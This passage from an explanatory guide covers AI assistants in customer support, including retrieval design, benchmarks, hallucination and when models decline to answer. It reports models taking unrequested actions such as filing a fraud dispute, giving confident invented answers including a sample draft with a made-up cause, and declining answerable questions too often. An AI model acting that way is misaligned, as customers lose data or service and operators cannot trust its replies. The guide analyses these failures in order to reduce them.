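Scores have risen quickly since then. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a later update, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% on one attempt and 20.6% on four in a row. On 1 December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3% on one attempt, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The gap between first and third place is about four attempts out of 485, so the three are practically tied. Artificial Analysis uses its own search setup and a different simulated customer, so the rise from 25.5% to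 51.3% is not an exact measure of progress. Even so, models have clearly improved a great deal in nine months, though they still fail about half the time.

### Why a routine lookup is easier

A banking task has many more places to go wrong than the question from the customer who wanted to move the backup program to a new laptop, which could be answered from one help page. One mistake is enough to fail the banking task. If an AI gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it will complete all ten only about 60% of the time. A score of 51.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI gets half of all support questions wrong.

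The steps also affect one another, as the credit limit example shows. Shi and colleagues used language models to sort the failures by cause. In about 23%, the AI had searched inefficiently or made an assumption when it should have asked. When a customer wanted to know which account had the highest referral bonus, for example, many models assumed that the customer meant credit cards. In about 4%, the AI accepted a customer's claim without checking it. Sierra also describes models that completed the task and then took an extra step nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute along with a card replacement. An AI assistant that can only write text can't make that kind of mistake, which is a good reason to be more cautious about giving it access to customers' accounts than about letting it answer questions.

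For tickets that do resemble the banking tasks, the cost rule favors review once the average loss exceeds $3.60, assuming an error rate of one half and the invented company's catch rate and review cost. Using AI for such tickets may not be cheap either. In March, GPT-5.2's best setup took an average of 26 minutes and $2.15 per task.

In one respect, though, the banking test is easier than real support. Shi and colleagues used language models to help write the bank's documents from a single database of products and rules, which kept the documents consistent with one another. An AI could therefore solve all 97 banking tasks without encountering an outdated page like the backup company's.

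## Finding the right documentation

A real knowledge base is messier than the imaginary bank's. It mixes old pages with new ones, and some fixes appear only in support workers' past replies. The search determines which of this material the model works from.

### Splitting articles into passages

A long help article covers many subjects, so the software usually searches short passages instead of whole articles. In *Before the Ticket*, Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella (2026) describe an assistant for people who use Purdue University's research computers. They split 849 pages of documentation into 5,388 passages of up to 900 characters. Each passage comes from a single section, includes that section's heading and never ends partway through a block of code.

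The heading matters because splitting a page into passages can separate an instruction from the words that limit it. If the backup company's help page mentions version 4 only in its title, the passage that tells the customer to delete the cache folder and restart won't include the version number.

More elaborate methods exist, such as having a language model write an introduction to every passage. Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?*, compared eight methods and found that the resource-intensive ones rarely beat simple splitting. Adding the article's title to each passage did well in most of their tests and requires almost no extra processing. They didn't test splitting along a document's own headings. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026), which covers 36 methods, reports that methods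 of that kind often beat fixed-length passages. Taiwo and Yusoff (2026), in *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents*, got a similar result with industrial manuals. Help articles already have headings and numbered steps, so a support team can split them there and add the title to each passage. None of the four methods Taiwo and Yusoff tried worked well on engineering diagrams, which is a reason to write instructions out in text even when a screenshot shows them.

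### Keyword search, search by meaning and reranking

Keyword search looks for the customer's own words. The usual formula, BM25, gives a passage points for each word it shares with the question, with more points for rare words. Repeating a word adds less each time, and the formula adjusts for length so that long passages don't score higher just by containing more words. Keyword search works well for error codes and command names, but badly when a customer writes "my files aren't showing up online" and the article uses the term "sync failure".

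Search by meaning compares lists of numbers that represent the question and each passage. It can match phrases that are worded differently, but it may overlook an exact term. At Purdue, the name of a particular computer in a question could outweigh the name of a command. Barezi and colleagues therefore search both by meaning and by exact terms, and take the top 40 passages from each search.

Reciprocal rank fusion is a common way to merge two ranked lists. Each passage gets 1 ÷ (60 + its rank) from each list, and the software adds the two numbers. A passage ranked first in one list and fourth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/64, or 0.0320. A passage ranked second in both lists scores 2/62, or 0.0323, so it goes ahead of the first passage.

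A second model, called a reranker, can then reorder the merged list. It processes the question and a passage together, which is more accurate than comparing two lists of numbers computed separately but too slow to do for every passage in the knowledge base.

Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026), in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, measured what each step adds, using 23,088 questions about 7,318 financial documents. Keyword search put the right document in the first five results for 64.4% of questions, and search by meaning did so for 58.7%. Merging the two raised the figure to 69.5%, and reranking the top 50 results raised it to 81.6%. When a language model first guessed an answer and the software searched for text resembling the guess, the figure was 54.4%, lower than with either search alone, probably because the guesses contained invented numbers.

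### Recall and precision

Two measures describe how well a search works. Recall at k is the share of all the relevant documents that appear in the first k results. Precision at k is the share of the first k results that are relevant.

Suppose the backup company has only ten articles, and the AI assistant searches them for the customer whose program stopped syncing after the update to version 5. Three of the articles are relevant.

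| Rank | Article | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sync stopped after an update (version 4) | No |
| 2 | What's new in version 5 | Yes |
| 3 | Installing the version 5 update | No |
| 4 | Restarting stalled uploads in version 5 | Yes |
| 5 | Choosing which folders to sync | No |
| 6 | Moving to a new computer | No |
| 7 | Where version 5 keeps files waiting to upload | Yes |
| 8 | Changing your password | No |
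| 9 | Sharing a folder | No |
| 10 | Understanding your bill | No |

The first five results include two of the three relevant articles, so recall at 5 is 2/3, or 67%, and precision at 5 is 2/5, or 40%. At k = 10, recall rises to 100% and precision falls to 30%. Retrieving more passages makes the search less likely to miss something but also gives the model more irrelevant text.

Recall and precision at 5 do not reflect how dangerous a wrong result is. If the company removed the version 4 page, the most harmful result, every other article would move up one place. The first five would still include two relevant articles, so neither measure would change. A support team should therefore also count how often the results include a page for the wrong version.

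### Why the version 4 page comes first

The customer wrote that the program "stopped syncing" after an "update". The version 4 page uses the same words, but the newer article uses the phrase "stalled uploads". *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where a search about whether a drug's approval is still valid returns the approval but misses the later recall notice because it uses different vocabulary. The "5" in the customer's message is a version number, which barely affects the meaning score.

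A model given the old page will probably follow it. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) took questions that models answered correctly on their own and added one outdated document. Two small models then got 30% and 37% of the answers wrong. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Larger models weren't reliably better, and an outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers. Software questions were less affected, with 17% to 35% answered wrongly when models were told to follow the document. But the models in the study already knew the right answers, while a model that has never encountered the backup program has no knowledge of its own that would contradict the page.

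The company could have prevented this in several ways.

The software can filter by version, excluding every passage that doesn't apply to the customer's version before ranking the rest. In Stuhlmann and colleagues' test of multi-version software documentation, one model answered 40.5% of questions correctly with ordinary RAG and 85.5% with a simple version filter. Their full system, which also stored a list of what changed between versions, reached 94.4%. The list helps with questions such as when a feature first appeared, because the answer may not be on any single page.

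The same approach works for product and region, for example where refund rules differ between countries. Publication dates are a poor substitute for version labels. Stuhlmann and colleagues point out that Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day. Ahmed and colleagues found that ranking newer documents higher reduced the errors from outdated ones by only 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and that wrong dates could cause outdated documents to rank higher.

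Barezi and colleagues use a gentler method, moving pages about a computer the user didn't mention below all the others. They chose this because ranking pages about the computer the user did mention higher had pushed useful general pages out of the results. For the sync question, moving the version 4 page down would be risky because it could still make the list if few other pages matched.

The company can't delete the page while some customers still use version 4, but it can state where the advice stops applying. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with a question dated before or after the advice had expired. Dates alone made little difference. With an explicit statement in the text of when the advice stopped applying, one large model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and another in 47. The backup company could write "Version 4 only. In version 5, this deletes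 files that have not been uploaded." Because the software splits articles, every passage needs that warning.

Filtering documentation by version works only if the version is right. Many customers write only "since the update", and the company's records may still list the version they had last week, in which case the filter would select the wrong page. Asking the customer which version they have takes one extra message, which is worthwhile when the likely answer involves deleting something.

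### When articles contradict each other

Labels don't help when two current articles disagree. Even carefully edited collections contain contradictions. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3% of the facts in Wikipedia conflict with other information there.

Software can look for contradictions before a customer runs into one. *CLASH* (2026) describes a system that searches for pairs of clauses that might conflict, then has a language model check them. It found five real contradictions in a university's policies and a US federal personnel manual. When context from the document was added to each clause, the search found 98% of conflicting pairs, up from 74%. Giving the checking model that context cut false alarms from 29 to 5. Someone still has to decide which clause is right.

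A team also needs a rule for conflicts between sources that nobody has resolved yet. The Purdue assistant combines the official documentation with a small model trained on past tickets. When they disagree on a concrete fact, such as a command or a link, it uses the documentation. That seems sensible, because old tickets describe how things worked at the time. But in a test on 400 tickets, the combined answers scored 2.66 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.20 for the ticket-trained model alone. The automated judges compared each answer with what staff had written, which favors a model trained on staff replies, but official pages also often lack the fix that worked.

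### Fixes that nobody wrote down

Masoero (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, gives an example from an Amazon service for running experiments on websites. A user reported that a long analysis job had disappeared. The AI assistant reasonably suggested that the job might be hidden from the default view or that a newer process had replaced it. The engineer on duty knew that a routine patch had restarted the computer and that the restarted job had hit a time limit. No documentation page mentioned the limit, so better search could not have helped.

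Past tickets contain many fixes that are missing from the documentation. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to compare the steps staff took in each ticket with the documented procedure and list any that the procedure leaves out.

Copying old replies straight into the knowledge base is a bad idea. A worker might have written "I've added you to the queue", which would be false if an AI assistant repeated it. Barezi and colleagues had a model rewrite such replies as advice the user could follow. They also removed 632 replies that still described an action the worker had taken or a temporary condition such as an outage. They left out 19,714 older tickets because many concerned equipment the university no longer had.

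### What the customer has already tried

Troubleshooting takes several messages, and the page that would help changes as the customer tries things. A customer who has already restarted the backup program doesn't need another article about restarting it, and one who has already deleted the cache folder needs help recovering files.

*RAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool built for this situation at Microsoft. A language model first divides each closed case into stages, such as the first symptoms, a suspected cause and the confirmed fix. The software then compares the current state of the open case with each of those stages. It returns the whole matching case and marks the stage that matched, so the person handling the ticket can read what happened next.

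The researchers tested it on 826 artificial cases written from Microsoft's Windows Server documentation. They searched once with only the customer's first message, once with the first 30% of the conversation and once with the first 60%. The table gives the share of searches that found at least one case with the same cause and fix.

| Part of the conversation used | Ordinary RAG | RAFT |
|---|---|---|
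| First message only | 67.3% | 84.2% |
| First 30% | 71.9% | 87.1% |
| First 60% | 76.9% | 88.8% |

RAFT was much better than ordinary RAG at finding a similar case, but only slightly better at supplying the solution. Given 60% of the conversation, RAFT's results contained 60.5% of the steps needed for the fix, against 59.0% for ordinary RAG. A test on real software bug reports showed gains of 10 to 17 percentage points in finding a similar case, but the test covered only 30 groups of duplicate reports. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether support workers solved more problems with RAFT.

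They also warn that a ticket may have been closed without a fix because the customer stopped replying. RAFT can filter out such tickets, but every artificial case in the main test had a usable solution, so the test doesn't measure how well the filter works.

### Testing a search on company documents

Two public tests show what a team can expect from an ordinary search. *WixQA* (Cohen, Burg and colleagues, 2025) pairs 6,221 help articles from Wix, a company that makes website-building software, with three sets of questions. The first has 200 real customer questions with answers written by Wix's support experts. The second has 200 questions condensed from chatbot conversations, and people tested each answer by following its instructions. A language model wrote the third set, with one question from each article.

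The researchers retrieved five documents for each question. An automated judge then scored how much of the information in the correct answer was there.

| Questions | Keyword search | Search by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Real, with expert answers | 73% | 81% |
| Condensed from conversations | 55% | 67% |
| Written by a model from the articles | 95% | 97% |

A team that tests its search on questions generated from its own articles will probably overestimate how well the search works, because such questions share the articles' wording and need only one article each. In contrast, 27% of the expert answers drew on more than one article. Better search also did little to improve the replies. For the condensed questions, switching to search by meaning raised the retrieval score by 12 points, but GPT-4o's score for factual accuracy rose only from 0.76 to 0.77.

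Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, with about 500,000 documents from an invented company, including chat messages, emails, support tickets and manuals. They deliberately misfiled some documents and created near-copies with changed facts. Across 500 questions, keyword search was clearly ahead.

| Method | Relevant documents found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
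| Keyword search | 68.4% | 68.8% |
| Search by meaning | 46.0% | 51.4% |
| AI exploring the files with search commands | 55.8% | 60.6% |

Keyword search did better than search by meaning even on questions phrased to avoid the documents' wording. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the models behind search by meaning were trained on public text, which doesn't cover a company's project names and abbreviations. Language models wrote the test documents, so results may differ on real company files. When a question called for every document on a subject, the AI that explored the files did better than keyword search (59.0% against 46.5%), but it could take up to ten minutes per question.

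Search by meaning did better on Wix's public help pages and worse on the invented company's files and the financial documents. Running both kinds of search is safer, and a team should then test the combination on its own past tickets. Sun and colleagues also found that recall fell as they increased the collection from 5,000 documents to more than 500,000. That is a good reason to keep internal chat and old project files out of a support knowledge base unless they contain answers that customers need.

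### What Airbnb learned from its support workers

In Airbnb's trial, 40 support workers gave feedback on more than 5,000 cases, at about 11 cases a day each. They compared drafts, decided whether to use them, judged the retrieved passages and noted any missing knowledge. Zhao and colleagues used this feedback to retrain the search and the model that wrote the drafts.

| Measure | Before | After ordinary labelling | After workers' live feedback |
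|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Precision at 8 | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Correct responses | 85.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% |

The middle column shows results for a system that Airbnb retrained on labels people had added later, away from live cases. That system achieved about half of the gain in recall and more than half of the other two gains, so live feedback deserves credit for only part of the before-and-after improvement. Live feedback also cut the time between updates from three months to weeks. Even after retraining, the first 75 search results left out almost three in ten relevant documents.

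In a separate comparison of about 2,000 cases, some workers gave feedback while handling the case and others did so afterwards. The timing made almost no difference for three of the four kinds of feedback, but for missing knowledge, reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the notes made during the case and 63.9% of those made later. A worker can probably still tell afterwards which draft was better, but may forget which unwritten rule or trick solved the problem. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend recording missing knowledge at once where response deadlines allow, and leaving other feedback until after the reply. Giving feedback took a median of 1.6 minutes. The pilot was short and covered only English, and workers might tire of the extra task over a longer period.

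### Who keeps each article up to date

Notes about missing knowledge are useful only if somebody acts on them. Each article should have a named owner who hears about product changes and has the authority to correct or withdraw it. For the sync page, that could be a technical writer who works with the feature's developers.

A fixed review date is a useful backup, but a new release can make an article dangerous in a single day, as version 5 did to the sync page. A product change should therefore trigger a review of every article that describes the changed part. A support worker's correction, a contradiction between articles, or a rise in repeat contacts about one subject should also trigger a review.

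When an engineer's reply differs from the AI's draft, Masoero's system at Amazon identifies what the documentation lacks and writes a correction, which a person must approve. Over 43 days it processed 499 tickets and found 92 gaps in the documentation. For 35 tickets where the AI had low confidence in its first answer, it answered again after the correction, and automated judges preferred the new answer 71% of the time.

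The system also monitors changes to the service's code and looks up which pages they affect. This check found nothing during the 43 days, partly because it covers only pages that somebody has already linked to the code. The backup company could have done this check by hand before releasing version 5, by searching its articles for "cache folder".

At Amazon, the system's records list most of the 92 gaps as fixed in one batch at the end of the period, so some known gaps may have stayed open for weeks. That delay may be acceptable when the gap is an undocumented time limit. But if a page tells customers to delete files they might need, its owner should remove it from the search the same day and write the replacement afterwards.

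## Writing the draft, and declining when the answer is missing

After the search, the model writes a draft from the passages it has received. If they don't contain the answer, the model should decline to answer, either by writing that the answer isn't known or by asking the customer for a missing detail, but models often write a confident answer instead.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the researchers and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trace such answers to two stages of a model's development.

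In the first stage of training, the model learns to continue text from a very large collection. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model can only produce a plausible date for a birthday that hardly ever appears in its training data. For a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

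The proof compares writing answers with checking them. If a model wrote only valid answers, anyone could use it to tell valid answers from invalid ones. Where nothing in the data distinguishes the two, a model whose probabilities fit the data will therefore write some invalid answers.

Most details of a small company's settings menu are probably as rare in the training data as a little-known person's birthday. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models behave in much the same way with rare concepts as with ones that don't exist, so a model might describe an imaginary setting about as readily as an obscure real one.

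Later training should teach the model to admit when it doesn't know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of AI models discourage this, because a model that gets one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank loses nothing by guessing. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

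OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports two models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is two points ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

### How sure a model should be before it answers

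A test can discourage guessing by taking points away for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is more than zero, the score for declining, only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the tester sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

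L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.9, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. A model that is 95% sure should answer, because it will earn 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average. At 90% it would earn 0 on average, and at 80% it would lose 1 point. If there is no penalty, t is zero and even a wild guess is worth making.

With a 9-point penalty for each wrong answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini averages −2.12 points per question on SimpleQA and o4-mini averages −6.51. Both would have scored higher by declining every question, for a score of zero, although nobody had told them about a penalty.

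A support team can work out a threshold from its own costs. At the invented backup company, a skilled worker's answer to a ticket about lost data costs an average of $18, including losses from the worker's own errors. A wrong answer costs an average of $500. If p is the probability that the AI assistant's answer is right, sending it unreviewed costs an average of (1 − p) × $500, which is below $18 only if p is above 96.4%. For a password reset, where a wrong answer costs $20 and a worker's answer about $8, the threshold is only about 60%.

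### Later results and objections

A threshold is useful only if the model can judge how likely its answer is to be right. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model 4,326 SimpleQA questions and stated the scoring rule with every question. The models declined more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough, and all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points. Newer models may judge their own accuracy better, but a team should test a model's confidence on the team's own tickets before relying on it.

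The study also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. This lowered all four models' ordinary accuracy because it removed some right answers along with the wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 71% to 61%. When the questions came with a stated one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard improved every model's score, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

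The mathematics shows that guessing is the best strategy on most tests, but it doesn't show how much of models' guessing the tests cause. OpenAI's own example fits poorly with the argument that tests cause guessing. The company released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it scored slightly lower on accuracy than the older o4-mini, so developers can evidently accept a lower test score in return for fewer errors.

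Changing the tests might also not be enough. In part of a model's training, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and better tests would not change that preference.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and declined is crude, and that real users rarely say how sure they want the model to be. For a support team, the crude sorting is probably the bigger problem, because a wrong menu path and an instruction that destroys files would be penalized equally.

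### Relevant passages can still be insufficient

Retrieval gives the model facts it never learned, but the model may still guess when the search doesn't find the answer. In the basic form of RAG, the software searches once, before the writing starts. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that the model then can't pause to request missing information, and may invent it.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient if they contain everything needed for a definitive answer. In one example, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the passage says that Ali lives in Paris. This is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the passage sufficient.

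The definition only requires the passages to contain a plausible answer, even if it is false, because software that checks them can't know the right one in advance. For the customer whose backup program stopped syncing after the update to version 5, the passage about deleting the cache folder is insufficient if it is marked "version 4 only", and the AI assistant should decline. If the mark is missing, the same passage counts as sufficient because it offers a complete and plausible answer.

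Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024 on three public sets of questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions when given no passages and 52% when given them. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined all of the questions without passages and 18.6% with them. Part of this drop was an improvement, since many of the passages contained the answer. But the models often gave a wrong answer when the passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

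A team could have an automated judge check the passages and decline to answer whenever they are insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro made this judgement with 93% accuracy on 115 human-labelled examples. On the public questions, though, this rule would have blocked many right answers, because models answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly despite insufficient passages. Sometimes the models had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the question was yes-or-no, so a guess had a good chance of being right.

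The researchers therefore combined the judge's verdict with the model's own confidence and had the model decline to answer when the combined score was too low. Among the questions the models still answered, this raised the share of right answers by 2% to 10%. A support team can require a higher score, because a general-purpose model knows little about one company's product and is unlikely to guess a menu path correctly.

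Training a model to decline was less successful. Joren and colleagues trained models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the answer, but the models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate method that rewards the model for judging whether the evidence is sufficient, picking out the relevant parts, and then answering or declining.

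### Questions about features newer than the documentation

The closest test to the backup company's situation uses the computer game Minecraft. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) gave 27 models access to the game's online encyclopedia as it stood on 31 March 2025, then asked them 700 questions with answers in that version and 300 about features that appeared in the encyclopedia later.

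One question was how many armor points a horse gets from copper armor. The right answer is 4, but the old pages described only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B correctly declined to answer and explained that the passages listed only those four materials. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item, so it would provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, working without passages, answered 8.

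Thakur and colleagues count a reply like Qwen3's as an error because a feature missing from old documentation may well exist. In technical support, such a reply would tell a customer that a button on their screen doesn't exist.

In 38 of 40 setups, models declined correctly more often with a single search than with no search (some models appear twice, with step-by-step reasoning on and off). This doesn't really contradict the earlier finding that passages made models decline less often, since Joren and colleagues counted all questions, including those whose answers were in the passages.

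When the models could search up to two more times, they declined correctly less often in 30 of the 40 setups, while their accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Giving them ten passages instead of five had a similar effect, as did rewriting the question and reranking the results. More related text probably makes a model more likely to find something that looks like an answer. Reranking can still help find the right page, but a team that improves its search should also test it on questions that its documentation can't answer.

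Neither larger nor newer models were reliably better at declining. The test was hard because the researchers put each question inside a short story about familiar parts of the game, which steered the search towards related but useless pages. Many customers describe their problems in a similar way.

A passage can also contain a wrong answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the right answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, then mixed the passage with four others that didn't answer the question. Small models told to decline in such cases did not reliably do so.

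### Rules for writing a draft

The backup company could give its AI assistant instructions like these:

> Answer only from the passages below. After each instruction or factual claim, name the article that supports it. Copy commands, menu names, file paths and version numbers exactly. If the answer depends on a detail the customer has not given, ask for it. If no passage answers the question for this customer's product and version, say so, explain what is missing, and pass the ticket to a support worker.

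Restricting the model to the passages keeps out steps from other backup programs. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), most models declined to answer when a passage was incomplete, but they often made up an answer if the question seemed answerable from general knowledge. Questions about a backup program often seem answerable that way because such programs have a lot in common.

Citing an article for each claim makes unsupported claims easier to spot and shows a reviewer where to look. A cited claim may still be false, or the article may not support it.

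A small change of wording can ruin a technical instruction. In *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation*, Palnikov and Gavrilova (2026) compiled 5,144 questions and answers about Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. They wrote 500 themselves, had a language model draft the rest, and checked them all by hand. They marked 44% of the answers as needing almost literal copying, because those answers consisted of details such as file paths, field names and version numbers. For the other answers, any wording with the same meaning would do.

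Asking the customer for a detail makes sense when they can supply it and it would change the answer. Otherwise, the reply should explain why there is no answer. The system in *PassiveQA* (2026) words its refusals differently depending on whether the knowledge base has nothing on the subject, or covers it but lacks a fact the customer can't provide. This distinction also helps the support worker who takes over and whoever maintains the documentation.

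### The backup draft with and without the rules

Without these rules, the AI assistant might write this to the customer whose program stopped syncing:

> Sorry about the trouble! This usually happens when an update damages the program's cache. Just close the program, delete the cache folder and start it again. Your files will be back in sync within a few minutes.

The help page supports deleting the folder and restarting, but only for version 4. The model made up the cause of the problem and the promise of a quick recovery.

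If the company has marked the passage "version 4 only", a draft that follows the rules could read:

> I'm sorry your files have stopped syncing. I haven't found instructions for fixing this in version 5. The closest article, "Sync stopped after an update", covers only version 4, so I'm passing your question to a colleague. Please don't delete or move any of the program's folders in the meantime. Could you send us the full version number and any error message you see?

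No article supports the request to leave the folders alone, so the company would have to add it as standard wording whenever the AI assistant declines a troubleshooting question. That seems worth doing, because a customer who gets no answer may search the web and find the version 4 advice.

If the passage has no version mark, the rules don't help. The draft would copy the folder's name exactly and cite the official article, but it would still tell the customer to delete the cache folder, and the customer would lose the files.

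### The cost of declining too often

A model that declines every question saves no work, even though it never misleads anyone. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9% of the time despite having enough information, compared with 21.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.0% for Qwen3 235B. These models are no longer current, but strict instructions can cause the same problem in newer ones. When Thakur and colleagues used another test's instruction to answer only from the supplied text, models declined many questions they could have answered.

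Suppose the backup company's new rules lead the AI assistant to decline 100 of its 1,000 drafts a week, of which 30 would have been faulty and 70 sound. (These figures are invented, like the company's others.) Workers then write those 100 replies at $8 each instead of reviewing drafts at $0.90 each, which adds $710 a week. Reviewers would have caught half of the 30 faulty drafts anyway, so the rules keep 15 errors a week from reaching customers, at a cost of about $47 each. The workers will also make a few errors of their own, which slightly raises the cost per error prevented.

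That is a good price if the average error costs $500, as with lost data, and a poor one if it costs $20, as with password resets. The company should therefore make the AI assistant decline more readily on subjects where errors cost more.

### LinkedIn's support system

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when LinkedIn put similar rules into practice. The company's AI assistant decided when to search a knowledge base of help articles, learning material and product documentation. It ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

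LinkedIn also automated the writing of the model's instructions. Its software produces many versions, scores them on test cases, then combines the best ones and makes further changes. It discards any version that breaks a company rule. In a test of deciding whether to search the knowledge base or hand over to a person, the best version's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 73.3% over two rounds. The test had only 30 examples, so this is a gain of two right answers.

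The researchers compared the full system with three simpler ones on 100 past support interactions, running each interaction several times. An automated judge based on GPT-4.1 graded the replies. Two of the simpler systems let the model control when searches ran but lacked LinkedIn's other additions.

| System | Replies with an unsupported claim | Complete replies | Overall score, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
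| Ordinary RAG | 5.3% | 78.7% | 2.59 |
| Model decides when to search, first version | 4.8% | 79.0% | 2.56 |
| Model decides when to search, second version | 6.2% | 75.0% | 2.48 |
| Full system | under 0.1% | 87.8% | 2.78 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to rules that make the model write from the retrieved articles, when there are any, instead of from its own knowledge. The full system's replies were also more often complete, meaning they dealt with every part of the question, even though strict rules might have been expected to produce more partial answers.

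The judge counted a reply as unsupported if any factual claim in it could not be traced to the retrieved articles. It did not check whether the claims were true.

A hundred interactions are also too few to show that the rate of unsupported claims is below 0.1%. Even if the judge found none, the rate across all of LinkedIn's questions could still be as high as about 3%, because a system with that rate would have roughly a 5% chance of getting through 100 different interactions without a failure. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 different interactions without a failure. Repeating one interaction many times shows how consistent the system is on that question, but adds little about other questions. The full system very probably makes fewer unsupported claims than the simpler ones, but how many fewer is uncertain.

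The judge makes mistakes too. On a separate sample of 100 chats with paying subscribers, it agreed with trained reviewers 87% of the time, close to the 92% rate at which the reviewers agreed with one another. But 13% disagreement is very large compared with an error rate of 0.1%. LinkedIn had also used scores from GPT-4.1 to improve the full system's instructions, which may have given that system an advantage over the simpler ones when the same model graded the results.

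The live test is stronger evidence that the system is useful. For two weeks, LinkedIn randomly assigned half of its users to the new system and half to its previous AI assistant, which used handwritten instructions and a fixed search procedure. The company had planned to run the test for four weeks but stopped early because the results were clear and stable.

| Measure | Previous assistant | New system | Size of the test |
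|---|---|---|---|
| Product and technical questions resolved without a person | 33.7% | 42.7% | 88,651 conversations |
| Cancellations completed without a person | 61.9% | 66.6% | 40,924 conversations |
| Cases sent to the right support team | 38.2% | 68.8% | 356 labelled cases |

The gain of 9 percentage points on product and technical questions has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. Customer satisfaction, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and response times got no worse. LinkedIn changed the instructions, the search and the grading together, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from stricter drafting.

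Wang and colleagues also point out that strict rules can't produce a correct answer when the knowledge base has no reliable article on the subject. The live test did not measure how many replies were false. A conversation counts as resolved if it never reaches a person, so a customer who believes a wrong answer and leaves can count as a success, while a customer the AI assistant rightly passes to a support worker counts as a failure. Judging an AI assistant by this measure alone would reward guessing, like the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

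## Checking a draft before it is sent

A faulty draft reads much like a correct one, so a support worker who only looks for anything odd will often miss the errors. It helps to know which errors to expect and how to check for each one.

### Eight errors to look for

| Error | Usual cause | Visible sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented policy or feature | The model fills a gap with something typical of similar products | A precise promise or menu name with no source | Find it in the product or on an official page |
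| Wrong version, plan or region | The search matched the subject and ignored the version | The draft names no version, or its menus differ from the customer's | Compare the page's labels with the customer's account |
| Missing warning or precondition | The software split the page, or the model shortened it | Often none, but be wary of any "delete", "reset" or "reinstall" without a caution | Read the whole page and ask what must be true before each step |
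| Right answer to a different question | The page covers the subject but not the request | The reply never mentions what the customer wants to do | Put the question in one sentence and find the line that answers it |
| Wrong diagnosis | Several faults produce the same symptom | "This happens because", before anyone has seen an error message | Look for evidence that rules out other causes |
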